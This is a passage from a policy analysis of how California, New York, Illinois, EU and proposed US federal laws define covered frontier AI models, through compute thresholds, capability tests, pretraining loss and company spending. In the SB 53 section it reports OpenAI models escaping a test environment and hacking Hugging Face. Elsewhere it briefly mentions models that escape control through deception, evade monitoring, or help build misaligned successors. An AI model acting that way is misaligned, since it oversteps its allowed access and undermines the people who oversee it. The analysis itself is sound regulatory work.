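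Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, and the largest may well be above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong post, guesses that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded it but several versions of the smaller Opus model did not. Under SB 53, one model above the threshold makes its maker a "frontier developer", but most of the law's duties apply only to that developer's frontier models. The duties a smaller model triggers therefore depend partly on whether its developer has also trained a model above the threshold.

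| SB 53 duty | Model below 10^26, developer has also trained one above | Model below 10^26, developer has trained none above |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework (revenue above $500 million) | Developer needs a framework, but only for its frontier models | None |
| Publish a report when releasing the model | None | None |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | None; the law only encourages it | None |
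| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use (revenue above $500 million) | None for this model | None |
| Protect employees who report catastrophic risks | Applies to the developer | None |

Anthropic is probably in the middle column. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic counts itself among the frontier developers that it thinks should be transparent. It must therefore have a framework and protect its staff. It can also publish a safety report on a smaller model, but SB 53 would not require one, even if that model were the most capable in the world when released. A rival that reached the same ability without ever training a larger model would have no duties under the law, however high its revenue.

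The gap is a little narrower for models that developers keep upgrading. Later training counts toward the total, so a series of upgrades could take a model past 10^26 even if no single stage came close.

The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap. The lower European threshold would still cover a model trained with, say, 5 × 10^25 operations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that European regulators can also designate a smaller model directly if it poses a systemic risk.

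Some of SB 53's gaps come from provisions other than its compute threshold. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a hack like this could go unreported even if the model's training compute were far above 10^26 operations. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, afterward asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

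### Algorithmic efficiency

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning better designs and training methods that get more out of each operation. This progress is hard to measure with any one benchmark because models soon reach top scores on it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistically combined many benchmarks into a single scale, which let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. They estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

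At that rate, the training compute needed for an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will be

C(t) = 10^26 / 6^t

after t years. One year from now it is 1.7 × 10^25. It falls below the European threshold when 6^t = 10, which gives t = log 10 / log 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the run would go from about $70 million to about $12 million in the first year, before any fall in the price of computing.

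The result depends on how fast efficiency improves, but not enough to make a fixed limit workable. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the computing needed for the ability would take 25 months to fall below 10^25 operations. At tenfold a year, it would take 12. Legislatures can easily spend that long passing and amending a statute.

Extending the curve very far would be a mistake, because many improvements depend on scale. At sixfold a year, an ability that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 would need roughly 3 × 10^23 by December 2026, about 300 times less. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A design in which only part of the network works on each token might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25.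 A small developer might then get much less than the full gain measured at the frontier. Some minimum amount of compute probably still matters for the most dangerous abilities, although nobody can say with much confidence what it is.

Nesov makes a similar point about Anthropic's disclosure. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods could cut this by a factor of three, so a developer would still need about 10^26 to match it. If that is right, the American threshold is only now beginning to miss models of that class. But his figures are guesses from outside, and Kaplan's disclosure showed that such guesses about Claude had tended to be too high.

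### Reinforcement learning and inference

If better pre-training were the only change, regulators could adjust by lowering the threshold from time to time. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argue in a joint essay that this will probably not be enough, because developers have also changed how they use compute. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, so an extra operation meant roughly the same thing from one model to the next.

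In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a math problem or writing a program, and a grader scores them. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones. Developers use this method to teach reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering.

The essay compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that was probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. The reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. The essay estimates that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Part of o1's gain came from letting it think for longer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the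 training.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case, because its scores come from a single model during reinforcement learning. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pre-training. That additional compute would have pushed a base model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations over the American threshold, but one trained with 5 × 10^25 would have stayed under it despite the large change in ability.

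Kaplan's own figures show the same pattern. According to Radar Digital's summary, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was ahead of o3 after pre-training but scored 137 on the index, while o3 scored 149. Anthropic did not test all the models under the same settings, so small differences may mean little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is harder to dismiss.

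Overall trends also show the change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the previous two, with the acceleration starting in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. The timing doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, but a threshold that legislators based on earlier models was bound to fit later ones poorly.

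Adding up the compute from each training stage may become less misleading for a while as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. When the joint essay appeared, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Companies cannot afford to sustain that growth for long, but it can move a large share of total compute into reinforcement learning, which the state laws count.

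Current rules are less clear about supporting work. Developers often train a separate reward model to grade the attempts, and the essay finds that the rules leave out this compute. The essay warns of a similar problem with distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

Training thresholds also miss improvements made after training, such as those from inference compute. The essay's other example is Claude Code, which makes a Claude model a much better programmer without further training by connecting it to external tools and databases.

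The writers still see a use for training compute, partly for the same practical reasons as Heim and Koessler. They also expect the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend most on compute. That claim fits Anthropic's disclosure better than it may seem to, because Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company may need an enormous amount of compute for experiments to discover how to train a good model with little compute. In that case, a large supply of compute still indicates a frontier company, even when the amount used to train a single model no longer shows whether that model is at the frontier.

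### Too many models above the threshold

A fixed threshold can also catch too much, because runs of 10^26 operations become more common as computing gets cheaper and investment grows.

Epoch AI's 2025 study forecast how many models would exceed such limits. It first projected the largest training run in each future year from investment, hardware prices and the length of the run. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest one roughly as they had been since 2010, and used that distribution to calculate the expected number of models. Epoch AI ran three scenarios to test how much the forecast depended on its assumptions.

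| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster, 2030 | Notable new models a year, 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | about 80 | 528 |

The counts include only "notable" models, those that are highly cited, widely used, expensive, state of the art or historically important, which leaves out many smaller ones. At the time of the study, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 operations, and only 156 of them were notable. Epoch AI also counts a base model and everything built on it as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are a single entry. A regulator that wanted a separate report on each released version would therefore have more reports to read than there are entries.

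*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how much compute developers as a whole will use for training and divides it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. It projects 103 to 306 models above the European threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (both 90% intervals). It also projects that each year will add more models than the year before.

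The 10^26 figure had a second American use in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule used the figure to decide which models' weights needed a license to leave the country. The Trump administration abandoned the framework that May. Had it stayed, Commerce Department officials would have faced the same problem their predecessors had with CTP, because a fixed number would have covered more ordinary products every year.

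Both forecasts may be too high. They rest largely on outside estimates of training compute, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that those estimates overstated the compute used for Claude. If other developers are also training powerful models with less compute than estimated, fewer models will cross the threshold than forecast, and more of the models below it will be powerful.

Whether 200 models are too many depends on what the law is for. If legislators fear a particular ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 will probably be at least as worrying as one trained with the same amount in 2026, even if many more companies have one. A threshold for this purpose should fall as algorithms improve. If legislators instead want to watch models that nobody yet understands, most of the 200 will be familiar types, and reports on them will distract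 regulators from the newest ones. That threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow.

Heim and Koessler sensibly recommend that regulators update compute thresholds over time. But a regulator has to know which of these two purposes a threshold serves before deciding whether to raise or lower it.

### Thresholds relative to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also tested thresholds that rise automatically. For example, a law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run to date. The number of newly covered models would then stay fairly steady, with a median forecast of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number, and the legislature would not have to keep amending the law.

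A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run so far suits a law about novelty but works badly for a law about dangerous abilities. Suppose the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, making the threshold 5 × 10^25. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold in a year, the trend in Epoch AI's median scenario, the threshold rises to 2.3 × 10^26, and a new model trained with 10^26 operations would be exempt. But if efficiency has also improved sixfold in that year, the exempt model can do what would have taken 6 × 10^26 operations a year earlier, more than the largest run at that time.

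A relative threshold is also harder to apply because it depends on the size of the largest training run, which companies usually keep secret. Anthropic's disclosure shows how inaccurate outside estimates can be. A regulator could require confidential reports and publish a new threshold each January, so that developers would know before training whether the rules applied to them. Even then, one company's unusually large run would raise the threshold for everybody and could release its closest rivals from their duties. A law could limit this effect by keeping models covered for some years after they first qualify, but that would not cover new models that are small and efficient.

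Six months before Kaplan's disclosure, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed a federal law covering developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The lower compute threshold would cover many of the efficient models that SB 53 misses, and the financial conditions would keep small companies exempt as computing gets cheaper. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic concedes that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that takes 6 × 10^25 operations today would reach the proposed threshold in twelve months.

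## Capability tests and the power to redraw the line

If the computing power needed for a dangerous ability keeps falling, a legislature could make the ability itself a legal trigger. President Biden's executive order, the May 2024 version of SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act all did this, though each also kept a compute threshold. Such a trigger doesn't go out of date when training methods improve, but it requires measuring what a model can do, which is much harder than counting the operations used to train it.

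### Definitions based on ability

The Biden order's broader definition listed three examples of dangerous ability: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to do such things, and models qualified even if safeguards kept customers from using these abilities. But the definition covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, so it would have excluded a small model that specialized in designing viruses. The Institute for Law & AI notes that for the order's reporting duties, the compute thresholds served as a placeholder until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. A company could therefore decide whether to report by counting operations, without considering the list of abilities.

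The May 2024 text of SB 1047 also covered models likely to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations could in 2024. This clause was unusual because it judged performance by common benchmarks but in effect set a compute threshold that fell as methods improved. A developer could have applied it before training by forecasting the model's performance. The comparison was awkward, though, because no model known in 2024 had used that much training compute.

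The 2024 performance standard was also fixed. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations takes about 10^26 / 6^2 = 2.8 × 10^24 operations two years later, which costs roughly $2 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. The clause would therefore have covered a larger number of ordinary models every year.

The EU defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. Like a relative compute threshold, this test suits a law about novelty better than a law about biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer when a better model comes out.

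To designate a model below the compute threshold, the European Commission must find that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, judged by seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The first five are the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and its results on benchmarks and other evaluations. The last two concern how widely the model is used rather than what it can do. They are its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users, and its number of registered end users.

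### How a regulator would apply one

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether a new model makes it substantially easier for non-experts to produce a biological weapon. A written exam in virology is cheap to run, but a model that passes it may be little help in a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a more direct method called threat simulation. Novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps in producing a weapon, some with the model and some without, and the assessors measure how much the model raises the success rate.

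The regulator also has to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, because better prompts, tools and scaffolds (the software that lets a model act on its answers) raise the scores. A regulator that tests a model without these aids may miss what a determined user could soon do with it.

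If 10% of novices succeed without the model and 18% succeed with it, the regulator still has to decide whether the model makes the task "substantially" easier, and compared with what. The answer may change if the control group can use last year's models as well as a search engine. These are legal and political judgments, and a court would have little basis for reviewing them unless the regulator had published its standard beforehand.

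Under a relative definition like Europe's, the choice of tests can change which model counts as the most advanced. On Epoch AI's combined index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. But Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering alone.

Developers can't run capability tests until there is a model to test. They can test partly trained versions, but reinforcement learning near the end of training can make a model much more capable. A capability trigger can therefore support duties at release, or a duty to guard the model's weights from then on, but not precautions during training. SB 1047 avoided this problem by relying on the performance one could reasonably expect, which made the law depend on a forecast.

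### Evaluation budgets

Agents, models that work through a task in many steps, do better when testers let them use more computing. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures this effect by giving frontier models a range of token budgets and estimating each model's time horizon on hacking tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time.

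| Measurement | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at the frontier | about 2 hours (2.5 million tokens per task) | about 14 hours (50 million) |
| Time horizon of one recent model | about 40 minutes (2.5 million) | about 4 hours (50 million) |
| A simulated attack that takes an expert about 20 hours | no model finished it (under 30 million) | first completed (30 million or more) |

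A law that covered models able to do eight hours of expert hacking would therefore include or exclude the same frontier model depending on the tester's token budget. The error is worst on the hardest tasks, because a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, from millions for an hour-long task to billions for a week's work. The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. The trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

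Extra computing doesn't raise all scores equally, so a regulator can't multiply every score by the same correction factor. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, computing beyond the usual budget made no difference, probably because the model can't check its work there by running a program. The regulator could write a computing budget into its rules, which would give developers and courts a definite standard, but it would need to raise that budget regularly because tokens get cheaper and attackers will be able to afford more of them.

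### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks a similar horizon for software and research tasks. The full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

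That figure applies to work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also gave models tasks that need judgment. When the models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trigger based on a week of human work would have to specify the kind of work.

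The horizons are imprecise. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error as large as the ordinary differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals more than four months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better at showing how fast models improve than at showing whether a particular model has crossed a line, which is what a legal trigger depends on.

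There is also a dispute about what the units mean. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. That is a serious problem for judging whether progress is speeding up, but a fixed legal threshold can still work because it depends only on which side of the line a model is on.

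### Showing that a model is below the line

Completing a dangerous task shows that a model has the ability, but failure may mean that the testers used too few tokens or a poor scaffold. Capability tests are therefore better for bringing a model under a law than for exempting it, and a developer that wants to rebut the European presumption has the harder task of showing that its model lacks the ability.

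Developers justify releasing a model partly by arguing that tests put an upper limit on its risk, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that they are running out of tests that can support this argument. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, likewise says that capability evaluations are "not on track" for the role that governments and companies expect them to play.

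Outside testers also depend on the developer for access. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. A regulator with legal powers could see such evidence without the developer's permission but might still be unable to publish it, in which case outsiders would have to trust its decision. Results also become outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

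### The dispute over pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, has proposed a measure that needs no exam. It is how well a model predicts text after pre-training. If the model gives probability p to each token that actually comes next, its loss is

loss = average of −log p

over all the tokens in a test text. A lower loss means better predictions. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the same quantity.

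Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, though he does not know what those capabilities will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he suggests that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. He is proposing an industry standard, but a legislature could use the same log-perplexity range as a trigger for legal rules.

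It would have less time to react than it might think. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Models would have taken 11 months to pass through Pachocki's window at the older rate, but would take about seven weeks at the newer one.

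Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4, 2026. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he objects to basing a limit on it because it leaves out reinforcement learning. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's own models. The figures below are from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), and the scores are on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

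| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss threshold of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. A loss threshold would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

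Kaplan has two further objections, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarizes in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A developer could change its training methods to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost, so loss lacks one of the main advantages of training compute. A limit on pre-training alone might also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents.

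Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model would fall inside Pachocki's window even though it predicts no better than the first. A regulator could fix this by dividing total loss by the number of characters and testing every model on the same secret text. OpenAI's published figures come from a small set of its own code, so no other company could reproduce them.

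Even on the same text, a less accurate model can have a lower loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that when a model becomes more confident, its perplexity gets worse unless its accuracy also rises enough. For example, on yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 90% of the time but always 99% confident has an average loss of 0.47, while one that is right 85% of the time and 85% confident has a loss of 0.42.

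Kaplan would add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors inside the companies to check the numbers. Pachocki also wanted "other measurements", so the two agree more than the headlines suggested. But each of Kaplan's additions brings back the problems of budgets, elicitation and access. Loss might work as one of several filters, any of which would be enough to trigger a review, but as the only filter it would have missed o3.

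### Designation model by model

A regulator that can designate individual models doesn't need a perfect general rule. The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the Annex XIII criteria, and the developer can ask it to reconsider after six months. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

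The Commission's capacity is more doubtful. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and by October critics were complaining about the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). If Kumar and Manning are right that at least 103 models will exceed the European compute threshold by the end of 2028, a unit of that size would struggle to test them all thoroughly, and even more so to search for dangerous models below the threshold.

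The United States has acted against particular models without a statutory definition of a frontier model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that June had called for voluntary government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) nevertheless calls the result a licensing system in practice.

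The legal trigger in Anthropic's case was an official decision under export law, and in OpenAI's it was a request. It is less clear what technical finding would lead to the same treatment for another model. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Case-by-case decisions like these can cover a dangerous model within days, whatever its training compute. But a developer can't predict whether its next model will qualify, and a court has no published standard for judging the decision. The European procedure is slower but gives developers and courts more guidance.

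### Routes for changing a definition

Most laws on frontier models rely on a number, so much depends on who can change it.

| Law or bill | Route for revision | Used by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A state department recommends changes each year; the legislature decides | No; the first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | The Commission amends the threshold by delegated act | No; the threshold is still 10^25 |
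| FRONTIER Act | A federal agency makes a rule | No; it is still a bill |

The final text of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have let a state agency set the compute thresholds from 2027. The original thresholds would have stayed in force if the agency did nothing. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the agency could not have lowered the $100 million cost condition to cover cheaper models, because the bill fixed it in statute. Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology can only recommend changes. If it recommends a lower threshold because of the Claude models that Kaplan described, the threshold will not change until the legislature passes a bill.

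A delegated act is a measure the Commission adopts under a power granted by EU legislation. Parliament or the member states' Council can block one within three months, and either can extend that period by three more. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the computing needed for a given ability falls by 36% in three months and 59% in six. Even so, a delegated act is far quicker than amending the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated implementation timeline, records that the EU amended the Act in 2026. The amendment left the figure of 10^25 unchanged.

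The Commission still has to decide whether to raise or lower the thresholds. Article 51(3) requires it to keep them in line with the state of the art and mentions "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the thresholds and hardware efficiency is a reason to raise them, but the Act doesn't specify which should prevail.

An American agency would normally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments, answer the important ones and issue a final version, which companies could then challenge in court. The Biden order told the Commerce Department to define and update the order's technical conditions. The department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order four months later. The executive branch could also update the numerical limits on computer exports, and was sometimes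 slow to do so.

The Supreme Court has also made it riskier for agencies to stretch the wording of old statutes. For forty years, federal courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine and accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended this practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

Suppose Congress defined a frontier model only as one "at the frontier of AI capability", and an agency decided that this included a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. Under *Chevron*, a court would have upheld that reading if it was reasonable. Now the agency would have to persuade a judge that its reading was the best one, and the judge might know little about benchmarks or token budgets.

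Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. If a statute covers models whose training compute exceeds an amount the agency sets by rule, a court would mainly ask whether the agency stayed within that power and gave sensible reasons. An agency that relied on a vague or much older statute would also face the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. The Institute for Law & AI describes a common arrangement that avoids much of this trouble, in which the statute contains a basic definition and expressly lets an agency write and update a more detailed one.

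## Triggers keyed to the developer's size

Compute thresholds and capability tests both require measuring a model, and models change every few months. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed that a law instead apply to any developer that spends enough on advanced AI. The law would regulate the developer's risky activities as a whole, including those that don't involve any particular model.

### The case for regulating companies

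The proposal compares AI with drugs and banking. American regulators approve drugs one product at a time, which works because a drug takes years to develop and seldom becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. The safety of a bank's products depends on how the bank is run, and a failure in its processes can quickly make a safe product dangerous. Much financial regulation therefore applies to firms rather than individual products, often with stricter rules for larger firms.

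Ball and Ramakrishnan think a leading AI developer is more like a bank. Its staff have to keep watching for new attacks on a widely used model. A saboteur inside the company, or a misaligned model that helps to build its successors, could compromise everything else the company makes.

Some risks also come from combining models. A developer could run dozens of small models as one system, although none would pass a compute threshold. It could also own a powerful agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. The two together might pose a risk that neither poses alone, and a rule applied to each model separately might not cover it.

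Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a report whenever a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, so someone has to judge whether another round of reinforcement learning counts as a substantial modification. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models they are training, storing or running. They would report big decisions between these regular updates.

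This is a good argument for company-wide duties, but it doesn't show what should trigger them. A legislature could require the same periodic reports from any developer that had trained one model above 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this as a possible intermediate step. In favor of a spending trigger, they argue that the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do, and that legislators without technical training can follow budgets more easily.

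### The sample statute

Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year or "plans to spend" that much in the current one. It defines the term as work intended to develop or train advanced models on large, diverse datasets, with the stated or foreseeable aim of handling a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better. Because planned spending counts, a developer could know that the law applied before it started a training run.

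Ball and Ramakrishnan offer several alternatives. A legislature could count only spending on compute, or it could set separate thresholds for compute and total research spending and cover developers that exceed either one, or only those that exceed both. It could also combine a spending threshold with a requirement that the developer has already done a training run above 10^26 operations.

Each measure has accounting problems, so counting dollars instead of operations would still leave disputes over what to include. Compute spending leaves out researchers' salaries and human-written data. Total research spending includes them, but then the company has to divide shared costs. For example, if the same chips train models at night and answer customers' requests during the day, the company has to decide how much of their cost is research.

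### Revenue tiers in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act

California, New York and Illinois consider a developer's size only if it has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, which they define by compute. The developer's revenue then determines how many duties it has. AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's original law also used compute to define large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test.

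All frontier developers in the three states must publish basic facts about a model when they release it, report critical safety incidents, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers have further duties. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, has two upper tiers based on both revenue and spending.

| Law or bill | Test for the upper tier | Additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Safety framework; risk assessments in release reports; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
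| Amended RAISE Act | Same | Same as SB 53, plus a statement of who owns the company and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same as SB 53, plus a yearly independent audit, a disclosure statement and a fee |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Safety framework; yearly independent audit; summaries of internal risks; registration and a fee |
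| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | All of the above, plus continuing review by a licensed outside body |

Illinois was the first state to require the yearly audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028 under the version of the bill published by the Illinois General Assembly. They check whether a developer has complied with the law, including by following its own framework. The federal bill's licensed reviewers would also judge whether the framework was good enough. The benchmark is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

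### Models below the compute threshold

Under an early version of SB 53, a company-wide duty could cover models below its compute threshold. In July 2025, the bill defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which analyzes that version, explains that a large developer's duties applied to its foundation models generally. The developer could exclude models that posed no material catastrophic risk from its safety protocol, but it had to describe how it chose them.

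Suppose a company trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and later trains a better one with 6 × 10^25. The July version of SB 53 would have required a release report for both. The enacted law requires a report only for the first, because the legislature limited the main duties to frontier models. If the legislature had kept the July wording, the law would probably cover the efficient Claude models that Kaplan described, assuming Anthropic has also trained a model above the threshold.

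Neither version would cover a company that had trained only the second model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it if its research budget exceeded $1 billion.

### Small firms with capable models

A company can spend heavily while earning little revenue. Suppose a lab spends $2 billion of its investors' money in a year, uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and sells nothing, using the model only internally. The state laws treat it as an ordinary frontier developer, so they don't require it to have a safety framework or to send the state any summary of the risks from its internal use of the model.

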